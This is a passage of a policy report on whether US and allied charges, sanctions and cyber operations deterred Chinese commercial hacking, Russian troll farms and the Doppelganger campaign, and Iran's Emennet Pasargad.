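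China also arrested several hackers that month at the request of American officials, who had supplied a list of names, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Chinese government complies with US request, arrests hackers*. Beijing did not publicise the arrests, and outsiders could not tell whether it had detained army officers or freelancers. Brookings' *Does America want China arresting hackers?* pointed out that hired hackers would make convenient scapegoats, but still considered the arrests China's first real action on American complaints about commercial spying.

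In December, China's state news agency described the theft of records from the US government's personnel office as an ordinary crime, and Lawfare relayed a report that Beijing had arrested hackers over the theft shortly before Xi's visit. If both accounts refer to the same arrests, the arrests also helped China deny that the state was responsible.

On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. In *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for Congress, Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) observed that China appeared to accept the American distinction between commercial theft and espionage for the first time. The deal did not cover ordinary spying, which could include the personnel office hack that had exposed the data of more than 20 million people, according to Roll Call's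 *U.S., China Reach “Understanding” on Economic Cyber Espionage* (2015).

Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" he asked, according to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). By mid-October the Treasury had not sanctioned anyone under the April order.

### What FireEye counted

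The main evidence for a decline comes from the security company FireEye, which had an unusually good view of Chinese hacking because victims hired it to investigate. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or working for Chinese state interests. FireEye found that these groups broke into victims' networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 times in the United States and 80 times in 25 other countries. It concluded that the decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

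The monthly counts below are approximate readings of FireEye's bar chart. *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016) gives the figure for February 2013, and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) gives the figure for September 2013. The other readings are Nguyen's.

| Month | Event | Active break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | The security firm Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, exposes Unit 61398 | More than 60 |
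| September 2013 | Obama raises the hacking with Xi for the second time that year | Just over 70 |
| December 2013 | | 55 |
| April 2014 | | 72 |
| May 2014 | Indictment, 19 May | 57 |
| June 2014 | | 54 |
| September 2015 | Arrests; agreement, 25 September | 10 |
| May 2016 | | 3 |

Nguyen uses these figures to argue that the indictment caused the decline, through the stigma of criminal charges. Mandiant had already named the unit in public, and Obama complained to Xi three times between June 2013 and March 2014, yet the hacking continued at much the same level. It began to fall in the month of the charges, and little of it remained by the time of the agreement.

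The May figure supports Nguyen's argument less than it appears to. The monthly counts from December 2013 to May 2014 add up to 361, but the whole study covers only 262 break-ins, so FireEye must have counted each break-in in every month it stayed active. A break-in that ended the day after the indictment would still be counted in May. Most of the drop from 72 to 57 therefore probably happened before anyone outside the US government knew about the charges. June is the first month that could show their full effect, and its count was only three lower than May's. The count had also dropped by about 15 in the autumn of 2013, without any indictment. Nguyen acknowledges that daily figures for May 2014 would make a stronger test.

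The 2014 decline stands out because the numbers never recovered. About 44 of the total fall of 69 came between June 2014 and September 2015. Such a slow decline looks more like an organisation winding down its work than hackers frightened by a press conference. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that FireEye saw the most dramatic drop in the summer of 2015. The agreement came too late to have caused that drop, but the sanctions order signed in April could have. FireEye also suspected that China had arranged a lull to spare Xi embarrassment on his visit.

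The last few bars are probably too low. Intruders can stay hidden for years, so FireEye would have discovered some of the early 2016 break-ins only after publishing. But this delay cannot explain a decline that started two years earlier.

### Better hiding, or a purge?

*The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) offers two other explanations for the apparent drop in Chinese hacking: China's hackers learned to hide better, and Xi's anti-corruption drive stopped officers from hacking on the side.

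Nguyen uses CrowdStrike's findings to argue that Chinese hackers had not simply become harder to detect. CrowdStrike saw a similar fall in hacking and found that the hackers were still using their old methods against important government targets. She reasons that they would have used better techniques there if they had them. But CrowdStrike could only describe the attacks it caught, which would naturally be those that used familiar methods.

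The hackers' behaviour in other countries is better evidence that they had not simply become harder to detect. While break-ins fell in the United States, FireEye and other companies saw more Chinese spying on Russia, Japan, South Korea and the Middle East. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, saw a group known as Mirage stop attacking American energy firms and turn to Russian government targets. Hackers who had learned to evade American investigators would presumably have evaded Russian ones too. The heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA, whose agencies have sources that private companies lack, also reported less Chinese hacking in 2016. FireEye blamed the decline when it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff. So the decline in the United States was mostly real, though some of the hacking moved to other countries.

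The anti-corruption drive is harder to dismiss as a cause of the decline. Xi launched it in early 2013, well before the decline, and most of the decline was over when he reorganised the army's cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015. Nguyen thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the drive had reached the hackers in May 2014. However, the purge of the army reached senior ranks later, and investigators opened cases against 16 senior officers in January 2015, in the middle of the decline.

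The indictment and the purge may also have worked together. *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb* (Wittes, 2015) quotes a November 2015 Washington Post story reporting that the army began dismantling its commercial spying in the months after the charges. According to the story, army leaders reviewed the hacking with Xi's approval and cracked down on officers who were selling stolen information to companies. The indictment alleged that one of the five defendants had built a "secret" database of intelligence on the steel industry for a state-owned company. If Xi already wanted the army out of commercial activity, the indictment gave him evidence and an embarrassment to blame on the culprits.

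The Post relied on anonymous officials, including current ones who had reason to want the indictments to look effective. Expert opinion also shifted. Two months after speaking of failed deterrence, Lewis said the charges had had "an amazing effect in China". By October 2016 he attributed China's compliance to its wish to modernise the army and reduce corruption.

A third possibility is that other units took over the hacking. Sanger (2016) found that Unit 61398 had largely stopped operating and that its hackers were scattered among other military, intelligence and private units. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had kept stealing commercial secrets throughout, according to the Post's sources, and it later took over much of the army's hacking. Mozur and Buckley, in *China's spies for hire*, attribute the transfer to the army's reorganisation and a series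 of sloppy attacks. But a transfer alone would not have lowered FireEye's count, because the 72 groups it tracked were not all army units. A transfer is a much better explanation for why the theft came back.

The most plausible account is that the charges hastened a clean-up Xi already wanted, and the threat of sanctions then got him to make a public promise. The evidence doesn't show how quickly the clean-up would have come without the charges.

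### The theft resumes

Some Chinese hacking continued after Xi's pledge in September 2015. FireEye found 13 Chinese groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between that month and June 2016, though in several cases it saw no data leave the network. In November 2017, U.S. prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm after asking China for help and receiving "no meaningful response". CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets* links them to a group known as APT3, which was still breaking into networks in September 2016.

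Geller reported that, according to experts, Chinese hackers then returned to their previous pace of theft as trade tensions rose under President Trump, and expanded into technology with both commercial and military uses. The Justice Department charged two Chinese intelligence officers in October 2018 over thefts from 13 companies, and two members of APT10 that December. In Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018), an analyst said an indictment might pause operations but probably wouldn't stop them.

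The APT10 case also shows that the American position had weakened since 2015. The administration considered adding financial sanctions, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them because he feared they would derail trade talks. More than three years after Obama's order, the Treasury had still not used it against China for commercial theft.

Later accusations were larger but no more successful. In September 2020 prosecutors charged five Chinese hackers from the group APT41, along with two Malaysian businessmen, over attacks on more than 100 organisations. Malaysian police arrested the businessmen, but the five hackers remained at large. In July 2021 the United States charged three state security officers and a fourth man over hacking by APT40, a group run from Hainan province. On the same day the EU, NATO, Britain, Japan and others joined the United States in condemning Chinese hacking,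 including a mass break-in at organisations that used Microsoft's email servers. None of them imposed sanctions with the announcement.

The next intrusions had aims other than commercial theft. The hacking group Volt Typhoon, which Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments exposed in May 2023, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water networks. US agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a war. In 2024 another group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) calls this one of the most severe breaches of US telecommunications.

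This time the Treasury imposed sanctions. On 3 January 2025 it sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, which the EU listed fourteen months later. On 17 January it sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology over Salt Typhoon and a Shanghai hacker, Yin Kecheng, over a break-in at the Treasury itself. In March prosecutors charged Yin and 11 other Chinese nationals on the same day, and the State Department offered $2 million for information leading to Yin's arrest, as GPS Daily's *Chinese hackers indicted in US for Treasury breach, other attacks* reported. Eight of the others worked for a contractor that, according to FDD's *Chinese ‘Cyber Mercenaries’ Targeted U.S. Government Networks* (2025), the Ministry of State Security paid for successful hacks.

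The charges and threatened sanctions did not visibly reduce Chinese hacking. In August 2025 security agencies from 13 countries warned that Chinese state hackers, including those behind Salt Typhoon, were still targeting networks around the world. By December CNAS had asked how the United States could urge its Asian allies to stand up to Chinese hacking when it would not do so itself.

### Why it worked in 2015

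Washington asked Xi to give up little in 2015. Lewis told MIT Technology Review that losing stolen trade secrets hurt particular companies and army units but was not a significant loss for China as a whole. In the inequality set out earlier, B was small for Xi, and smaller still if he wanted his officers to stop moonlighting. Access to an enemy's power grid or telephone network is worth far more to a government, and China has never promised to give it up.

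China could also avoid the penalty. Sanctions on large Chinese companies would have hurt much more than charges against five officers, and Xi had a state visit to protect. Maurer (2016), in *What's Next for the U.S. and China in Cybersecurity*, agrees that serious talks required the threat of sanctions. When Beijing sent its delegation, the White House held the sanctions back, so China could see that restraint made punishment less likely.

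That link weakened from 2018. The Trump administration justified its tariffs partly by Chinese theft, but also by the trade deficit and Chinese industrial policy. Beijing could not expect to escape the tariffs by controlling its hackers, so p0 in the model had risen. This could explain why the theft returned as trade relations soured, but it may also have returned because the Ministry of State Security had finished taking over the army's work.

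American officials could also check on the promise, because a working group met several times a year after the agreement and security companies could see activity on their customers' networks. The agreement was also fairly clear about which hacking it banned, although FireEye could not always tell why a group wanted software with both military and commercial uses, such as navigation software. It is much harder to draw a line for intrusions like Volt Typhoon's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* blames past failures partly on rules that depended on proving harmful intent, and proposes treating any military presence in civilian utilities as unacceptable. It also concedes that sanctions and travel bans compete with other priorities, as Mnuchin's veto had shown.

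Obama and Xi promised nothing about covert influence in 2015. A similar agreement on covert influence would need a definition that both governments accept. Beijing would also have to value these operations as little as Xi apparently valued his officers' stealing trade secrets on the side.

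## Did charges and sanctions stop Russian influence operations?

Charges and sanctions did not stop either of the two best-documented Russian influence contractors, the Internet Research Agency and the Social Design Agency. Each was still running campaigns in the West more than two years after Western governments first acted against it. They lost accounts, websites and staff time because of these measures, but a military cyber operation and an anonymous leak seem to have caused them more trouble than any charges or sanctions.

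### The Internet Research Agency after its indictment

In February 2018 prosecutors charged the agency and Yevgeny Prigozhin, the St Petersburg businessman close to President Putin who paid for it. The agency's fake American accounts posted about the indictment the same day. One told Donald Trump that the charges disproved his talk of a hoax, and another complained that prosecutors had not indicted any illegal immigrants.

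Prosecutors quoted these posts in a criminal complaint they unsealed in October 2018 against Elena Khusyaynova, the chief accountant of Project Lakhta, Prigozhin's umbrella operation for the agency and its sister companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged with Interfering in U.S. Political System*, the project's proposed budget was more than $35 million between January 2016 and June 2018, including more than $10 million for the last six months. That is roughly $1 million a month in 2016 and 2017 and $1.7 million a month in the first half of 2018.

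The increase is weak evidence that the indictment failed to deter the agency, because its managers probably drew up the early 2018 budget before they knew of any charges, and the money also paid for work aimed at Russians, Ukrainians and Europeans. Stronger evidence is that the fake accounts kept supporting and attacking candidates in the 2018 elections, and that a US attorney said in October that the conspiracy "continues to this day".

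US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, then took more direct action. The Los Angeles Times (2019) carried a Washington Post account of the operation, based on anonymous officials. From October 2018, American operatives sent emails, pop-ups and direct messages to the agency's staff and to Russian military hackers, telling them that the United States knew their real names and online handles and that they should stay out of other countries' affairs. Cyber Command cut off the agency's internet access on election day in November and for about a day afterwards, to stop it from casting doubt on the results during the vote count.

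The trolls complained to their system administrators about the outage. The messages worried some managers enough that they started an internal investigation into who was leaking personnel information. Nobody has reported a comparable reaction to the February indictment, although it named thirteen people. The indictment may have caused alarm that outsiders never heard about, and the officials who described the cyber operation had good reason to present it as a success.

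Cyber Command's blackout accounts for perhaps two quiet days around the 2018 vote, though they mattered because false claims of fraud would have done the most damage then. Senator Mike Rounds was too generous in crediting Cyber Command with the absence of successful Russian interference. US officials had already concluded in August, two months before the first messages went out, that the Russian effort was less aggressive than in 2016, and Facebook blocked 115 accounts on the eve of the vote after a tip from American law enforcement. One defense official described the operation's aim as injecting "a little friction". Another said it would not convince "the decision-maker at the top", and Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, called it a pinprick.

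### Concord goes to court

The prosecution ran into trouble when Concord Management and Consulting, a Prigozhin company accused of financing the agency, hired American lawyers and pleaded not guilty. A company can appear in court through its lawyers, so nobody had to leave Russia. Concord also gained a defendant's right to see the prosecution's evidence. In January 2019 prosecutors complained that someone had altered some of the material they had handed over and published it online to discredit the investigation.

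On 16 March 2020, weeks before the trial, the Justice Department asked the judge to drop its case against Concord. Its motion described Concord as a company with "no exposure to meaningful punishment in the event of a conviction" (Jurecic, *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm*, 2020). The judge agreed the same day. Her order dismissed the conspiracy count against Concord and its sister catering firm "with prejudice", so prosecutors can never bring it again (emptywheel, *Yevgeniy Prigozhin Wins His Asymmetric Legal War against DOJ*, 2020). The charges against the Internet Research Agency and the thirteen individuals remained in place.

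The Washington Post (2020) treated the case as an example of foreign organisations fighting back against American charges. The case also shows that an indictment alone can harm the prosecution more than the defendant. Concord had no American assets to lose and stood to learn how the United States detects election interference. Prosecutors can largely avoid this problem by charging only people, since a person who wants to see the evidence generally has to appear in court.

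### The move to Africa

Prigozhin's organisation meanwhile expanded into Africa, running campaigns for African audiences and hiring Africans to run campaigns for American ones. In October 2019 Facebook removed three networks that targeted eight African countries, including Madagascar, Mozambique and Sudan, and linked them to Prigozhin. In March 2020 it removed 49 Facebook accounts, 69 pages and 85 Instagram accounts that people in Ghana and Nigeria ran, mostly for an American audience. Facebook traced the network to a Ghanaian charity and to people associated with the Internet Research Agency's earlier work. Some of the Ghanaian staff apparently did not know whom they were working for.

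The Ghanaian office looks like displacement, since it had the same target but different staff. The indictment may have contributed to the move, but so may the platforms, which had learned to look for accounts run from St Petersburg. The campaigns for African audiences can be explained without displacement, because Prigozhin had commercial reasons to influence politics there. He also owned the Wagner mercenary company, which was selling its services to African governments in the same years.

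In September 2020, two and a half years after the first indictment, prosecutors charged another employee, Artem Lifshits, with conspiring to commit wire fraud. Lifshits was a manager in the department that targeted Americans. The U.S. Department of Justice said the project's influence operations were still going on. In November 2022 Prigozhin publicly boasted that Russia had interfered in American elections and would continue to do so.

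Yevgeny Prigozhin's quarrel with the Kremlin finally broke up his media business, which closed within days of his mutiny in June 2023. He died in a plane crash that August. None of the thirteen people indicted in 2018 has stood trial. The charges probably stopped them from traveling to countries that would arrest them, which had some value because two of them had toured the United States in 2014 to gather material. But staff in Ghana could do much the same research online.

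### Cloned newspapers

By then another contractor was doing similar work for the Kremlin. In 2022 the Social Design Agency and its partner Structura began copying the websites of newspapers and broadcasters, including Der Spiegel, Bild, the Washington Post and Fox News. Each copy looked exactly like the original and had a nearly identical web address, but it carried one fake article surrounded by links to the outlet's real stories. Fake social media accounts posted links to the fake article. Researchers exposed the campaign within months and called it Doppelganger.

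| Date | Measures against the agency |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | EU sanctions on seven people and five entities |
| March 2024 | US sanctions on the agency, Structura and their heads |
| September 2024 | US seizure of 32 web domains; publication of an FBI affidavit |
| October 2024 | UK sanctions on both companies, a third firm and senior managers |
| May 2026 | UK sanctions on 49 of the agency's staff |
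| November 2026 | EU sanctions on the agency and 24 people who work for it, under the newer regime against Russian destabilisation |

The 2023 figures come from EU DisinfoLab (2024), a Brussels group that tracked the campaign from early on. The October 2024 entry comes from AFP's *U.K. Sanctions 3 Russian PR Firms, Senior Managers* (2024), and the November 2026 entry comes from the Council of the EU's announcement of 16 November. No American prosecutor has publicly indicted the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze. The Justice Department instead used money-laundering and trademark law to seize the domains, which works immediately whether or not anyone arrests him.

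Ten months after the first EU listing, EU DisinfoLab wrote that defenders had managed "to wound but not kill the operation". One way it survived was by continuing to advertise on Facebook and Instagram, even though EU sanctions bind their owner, Meta, which runs its European business from Ireland. Check First's *Influence by Design*, a report by three research groups, matched the agency's own files to Meta's records and counted more than 8,000 political adverts on Meta's platforms. Some of them ran after the agency came under sanctions. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, found that the operators could still spread misleading political adverts by not labelling them as political.

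The FBI's domain seizures in September 2024 did not end the campaign either. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* identified 959 Doppelganger posts on X between 3 November and 4 December 2024, about 30 a day. CeMAS found the same network active in Germany that November, with some accounts publishing posts and others amplifying them.

It is harder to say whether the campaign shrank. The previous winter, the German Foreign Office had counted more than a million German-language posts from over 50,000 fake accounts in a single month. The later figure of 959 can't be compared directly with that count because the two studies used different methods, and counting every repost by every bot gives a vastly larger number than counting only original messages. No published series tracks the campaign with one method from before July 2023 until after September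 2024, so nobody can measure how each round of sanctions affected its volume.

The agency's own numbers are no substitute. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Leaked Kremlin files reveal efforts to sway 2024 EU elections* reports that the agency's internal documents claimed more than 33.9 million social media comments and nearly 40,000 other items, such as videos and memes. The agency had little more than 100 employees. Even over a full year, that would be about 93,000 comments a day, or more than 900 per employee, so either bots and outsiders posted almost all of them or someone made the figure up.

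The measures also failed to cut the agency off from its suppliers. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a review for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, cites a 2026 finding by EU DisinfoLab that the agency could still use online intermediaries in Estonia, hosting in the Netherlands, advertising services in Ireland and, in Germany, "cloaking", which shows moderators a harmless page and everyone else the real one. All four countries had been bound to enforce the sanctions since July 2023.

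Replacing a seized website is also cheap, since a new web address costs a few dollars. Many of the cloned sites were crude, and the forensic researchers Colley cites suspected that the operators put little effort into them because they expected to lose them. The seizure of 32 domains therefore hurt the operators far less than it would have hurt a real newspaper.

### After the sanctions

A second leak shows some of the agency's work in 2025, when it was under American, British and EU sanctions. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen internal files and chats. One file reports on "Operation Pig's Head", in which a team left severed pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris in September 2025. Courts in Serbia later convicted three Serbian men, who had acted on the orders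 of Russian intelligence. Other files cover green paint thrown at Paris synagogues, and vandalism in Germany, where vandals filled the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars with foam and left stickers that pointed to the Green Party.

The files also include false stories, one of which claimed that President Zelensky had bought a luxury flat in Dubai for his mother. It received more than 86 million views, according to an internal report that *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* dates to 9 June 2025 from its metadata. Plans for 2026 covered the Armenian election, a fake think tank, and a network of reference sites. Baker and Bengani (2026) report in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* that the network was meant to influence AI chatbots as well as people.

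Many of the files have no clear author, so the presidential administration or another contractor may have run some of these operations. The view counts are as doubtful as the comment counts, but the agency was plainly not winding down.

The agency seems to have chosen to add vandalism and other physical provocations alongside its fake websites, rather than being pushed into them by sanctions. A planning document dated by its metadata to May 2023, two months before the first EU listing, already called protests in NATO countries an important supporting measure and claimed that people living abroad were available for them. James Pamment, who studies the agency at Lund University in Sweden, called the pattern "reckless escalation".

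### Did exposure help the agency?

The first leak, in 2024, gave the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Estonian outlet Delfi about 3,000 of the agency's files. Rid studied them and argued in a podcast interview, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), that Western alarm had given the campaign its biggest boost. The agency's most important audience, in his view, was the Kremlin officials who paid for it, and Western press coverage was the best proof of success it could show them.

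The files support the part of this argument about the agency's sales pitch. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about its work. In some internal reports, the agency boasted of being exposed before it gave any figures for what it had done. A promotional video made for the presidential administration mentioned the exposure, and the name Doppelganger, in its first sentence. The agency had little else to show, because few people engaged with its posts. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) reviewed more than 3,000 leaked documents for *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*. They also concluded that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had used the countermeasures to strengthen its position.

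Whether the sales pitch worked is less certain. The agency kept its Kremlin work, but Russia was fighting a war against a country that depended on Western aid, so the Kremlin had reason to keep paying for anything that might reduce that aid. To show that exposure brought in money, researchers would need evidence that officials raised a budget because of press coverage or chose the agency over an unknown rival. The reported files do contain hints that exposure helped. According to one message in the second leak, the more Russia takes part in influence campaigns around the world, the stronger its image as a global power, and an official who believes this would see being caught almost as a benefit.

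Some press coverage was itself the aim of the operation. The report on the pigs' heads ends with a long list of articles in French, English and Russian. Those articles spread the fear and anger the operation was meant to cause, and the early ones appeared before the agency could be named. A newspaper story about a Russian disinformation firm is a different kind of success, and only that kind helps show whether public attribution backfires.

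Rid does not think exposure always helps the operator. He says the agency can sell the alarm that exposure causes, but that taking away its accounts, domains and servers works. He also thought the 2024 leak had probably embarrassed the agency in front of its funders. The second leak largely confirms that guess, and shows that the first took up the agency's time and money and damaged its client's trust. Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the presidential administration, demanded to know why Gambashidze's staff had taken notes at closed-door meetings. By June 2025 she was receiving reports on the physical disconnection of webcams and microphones in the office, plans to move to Russian VPN software, and how often Gambashidze had come to work.

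The damage came from losing secrets, and nobody has established who took them. Rid speculated that an American intelligence agency might have been responsible, because someone seemed to have removed material about American targets, but he stressed that the Russian company's security was poor enough for others to have got in. The Justice Department published its affidavit in September 2024, just as the leak was becoming public. The affidavit also quoted internal documents, so it may have contributed to the company's crackdown on its staff. A sanctions notice that only names a company doesn't give its managers the same reason to suspect their colleagues.

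EU DisinfoLab pointed out that each report exposing an operation uses up a small organisation's staff time and legal budget and can put researchers at risk, while the operators seem to have plenty of money.

### RT and Tenet Media

RT, the Kremlin's foreign-language broadcaster, is a clearer example of displacement. The EU banned it in March 2022, days after the invasion of Ukraine. Colley reports that visits to its site from search engines fell by 100%, visits from social media by 70% and total worldwide traffic by 18%. RT then set up mirror websites and reposted clips through other YouTube channels, which took time and money and worked less well.

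RT also went into covert work. Its editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, spoke publicly of building "an entire empire of covert projects" for Western audiences. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two RT employees over one of these projects. According to the indictment, RT had used shell companies to send almost $10 million to Tenet Media, an American company that paid well-known right-wing commentators to make videos. The commentators, whom prosecutors did not charge, said they had not known where the money came from.

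On the day of the charges, the Treasury sanctioned Simonyan and other RT staff. Within two weeks the State Department had sanctioned RT's parent company and Meta had banned RT from its platforms worldwide. Tenet shut down, and YouTube deleted its channel, which had 316,000 subscribers.

This was the fastest result American prosecutors got against a Russian influence operation, because the operation depended on people inside the United States. Tenet needed American bank accounts, staff and a YouTube channel, and its founders could be arrested. The two RT employees were in Russia and are still free. The case probably made American media companies warier of mysterious foreign investors, which would make a similar project harder to set up. Nobody has shown that it persuaded RT to give up covert work, and Colley considers the longer-term deterrent effect of such prosecutions unclear.

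### Why Russia kept going

Nguyen's conclusion that charges failed to deter Russian disinformation rests on hacking cases, so it leaves out the Internet Research Agency, whose staff mostly lied rather than hacked. She looked at four sets of charges against people working for the Russian state:

| Announced | Accused | Alleged hacking |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Two FSB officers and two others | Yahoo email accounts |
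| July 2018 | Twelve GRU officers | Democratic Party and the Clinton campaign |
| October 2018 | Seven GRU officers | Anti-doping and other international bodies |
| October 2020 | Six GRU officers | Worldwide attacks by the group known as Sandworm |

Three of the seven officers charged in October 2018, and one of the six charged in 2020, had already been charged in July 2018. This overlap is weak evidence that the charges failed to stop the operations, because prosecutors often take years to bring a case and the anti-doping hacks in the October case took place before the July indictment. The 2020 Sandworm case is better evidence because it included an October 2019 attack that defaced thousands of Georgian websites, and the July 2018 indictment had already named the GRU unit responsible. In April 2022 the State Department offered up to $10 million for information on the six officers, and Microsoft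 found the group attacking Ukraine.

Nguyen first explains the failure by motive. She classes the Russian operations as a mixture of profit-seeking, which under her theory indictments don't deter, and a wish to dominate. The profit label is strained, because the GRU stole the Clinton campaign's emails to damage a candidate, and there is no sign that it tried to sell them. Her second explanation, which doesn't depend on motive, is that the Russian state gains more from a successful disinformation campaign than it loses from the embarrassment.

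She also quotes Laura Galante, a cybersecurity analyst, who thought that Russians were "less affected by shame" than the Chinese, who had felt demeaned by the 2014 indictment. Galante said this in 2016, before the United States charged any of the Russian officers, and her prediction held up well. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) similarly described Russian operators as remarkably indifferent to the consequences of their campaigns, which makes them easier to spot and harder to deter.

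Indifference to shame is only part of the explanation. Sanctions do more than shame, but Russia was already under so many that new ones could hardly make a difference. The Treasury had sanctioned Prigozhin over Ukraine in December 2016, fourteen months before his indictment. The EU had adopted eleven packages of sanctions over the war before it listed the Social Design Agency. If the Kremlin had ordered the agency to stop, Russia would have remained under almost exactly the same sanctions, so p0 was close to p1 in the earlier inequality.

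The benefit of influencing Western voters also rose once the war began, because Ukraine depended on aid that those voters could end. Gambashidze's firm had one main client in Moscow, so it lost little from a ban on doing business in the West as long as intermediaries would still sell it hosting and adverts. The translators and video makers on the British sanctions list of May 2026 have more to lose because they may want to work or travel abroad, but it is too early to tell whether the agency will find it harder to hire.

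Defence may have changed Russian operations more than punishment did. The most damaging Russian operation of 2016 was the theft and release of Democratic emails, which journalists around the world reported on. The leaked files Rid examined contained nothing like it. Instead of trying to fool reporters, the Social Design Agency copied news websites, which reached far fewer people. In October 2024 Rid attributed this partly to warier journalists, better-protected campaigns and more aggressive platforms. Colley notes that some of that protection has since weakened because Facebook and X now put less effort into moderation.

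## What happened after Iranian, Chinese and North Korean operators were named?

Nobody has shown that any Iranian, Chinese or North Korean group gave up after American prosecutors named its members. Iran's best-known influence contractor changed its name and carried on. Chinese fake accounts kept posting, and North Korean hackers went on to steal far more than before, although they seem to have more trouble turning what they steal into money they can spend.

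### Emennet Pasargad

Before the November 2021 charges and sanctions, the U.S. Treasury had already sanctioned Emennet Pasargad in February 2019 for helping the cyber arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The company was then called Net Peygard Samavat, and according to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Iran Cyber Actors* (2021), it renamed itself to evade the 2019 sanctions. The company and its manager, Mohammad Bagher Shirinkar, were already under U.S. sanctions when it ran its campaign against the 2020 election.

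According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged for Cyber-Enabled Disinformation and Threat Campaign*, the hackers did more than send threatening emails. They tried to get into about eleven state voter websites and downloaded data on more than 100,000 voters from one of them. They used some of it in a fake video of someone casting fraudulent ballots. The day after the election, they tried to log back in to an American media company's network, which would have let them publish false stories, but the FBI had already warned the company and the stolen passwords no longer worked. The Anchorage Daily News (2021) reported that Cyber Command and the National Security Agency had also acted against the campaign. Better defences and military action had already hampered the campaign a year before prosecutors charged anyone.

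Emennet Pasargad was still active a year after the charges. In October 2022 the FBI warned that the company was stealing and leaking data, mostly from Israeli organisations, behind false identities. The FBI's *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024), written with the Treasury and Israel's cyber agency, covers the next two years. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the company tried to contact the families of Israeli hostages while posing as Hamas. That December it broke into an American television streaming service to show its own material about the war, presented by an AI-generated newsreader. During the Paris Olympics it sent threats to Israeli athletes in the name of a French far-right group. Prosecutors had described a similar tactic in 2021, using the name of the Proud Boys.

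By mid-2024 the FBI had learned that the company was using another name, Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan, for staff and financial matters. The company had also set up two hosting businesses, which rented servers from European providers, including one in Lithuania, and passed them to the company's hackers. The FBI thinks this was meant to hide who was behind the attacks. It may also have helped the company get around sanctions, which make it hard to rent servers in its own name.

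Running two sham businesses takes staff and money, so the sanctions may have slowed the company a little. At a RUSI meeting in September 2025, officials and researchers said that sanctions had constrained Iranian operators more directly than Russian ones, particularly by limiting their access to Western technology and finance. This was their impression, and nobody had measured it. The FBI found the company using European servers, well-known commercial VPN services and several AI tools, which suggests that the restrictions were easy to get around. American authorities seized the web address of one of the sham hosts, but the company replaced addresses often. A fake activist group it ran used three between July and October 2024.

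The strongest sign of deterrence is that no public report attributes another campaign like the 2020 emails to the company. But the war in Gaza gave the company other priorities, and Iran had other people to do the work. Microsoft also reported in October 2024 that the company was scouting American election websites and media outlets.

Shirinkar seems to have kept his job throughout. In December 2025 the State Department offered up to $10 million for information on him and a longtime colleague. According to Iran International's *US offers reward for information on two Iran-linked cyber actors* (2025), the department said he oversaw the group, now called Shahid Shushtari and part of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command. Former US officials at the RUSI meeting said they preferred to name individuals because groups dissolve or rebrand, while people can be followed for years. Naming Shirinkar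 helped investigators follow the company through its name changes, but it apparently did not persuade his employers to replace him.

The EU listed Emennet in March 2026, seven years after the first American listing and three years after the attack on Charlie Hebdo. Emennet was the first Iranian organisation on the EU's cyber list, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The Risk of Making Offensive Cyber the New Shiny Silver Bullet*. The commentary questions whether listing Integrity Technology Group fourteen months after Washington did was consistent with deterrence, and the EU took far longer to follow Washington on Emennet. The Circuit reported that in September 2026 the State Department still described Shahid Shushtari as a unit that attacks American organisations, but six months is too short to judge the EU's measure.

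### The stolen Trump campaign emails

The 2021 charges were also meant to warn other Iranians away from American elections, but the Revolutionary Guards interfered again in the next presidential election. From at least May 2024, their hackers broke into the accounts of people working for Donald Trump's campaign and offered what they stole to journalists under the name "Robert". On 27 September 2024, prosecutors charged three men over the theft. The Treasury sanctioned one of them, Masoud Jalili, and also sanctioned six more Emennet employees over the 2020 election interference, according to USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians for Election Interference*.

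Rudaw reported that major news organisations had decided not to publish the material. That badly hurt the operation, which relied on others to publish the leak. But a month after the charges, Reuters found that Robert had persuaded smaller outlets to publish it, including a political action committee and an independent journalist.

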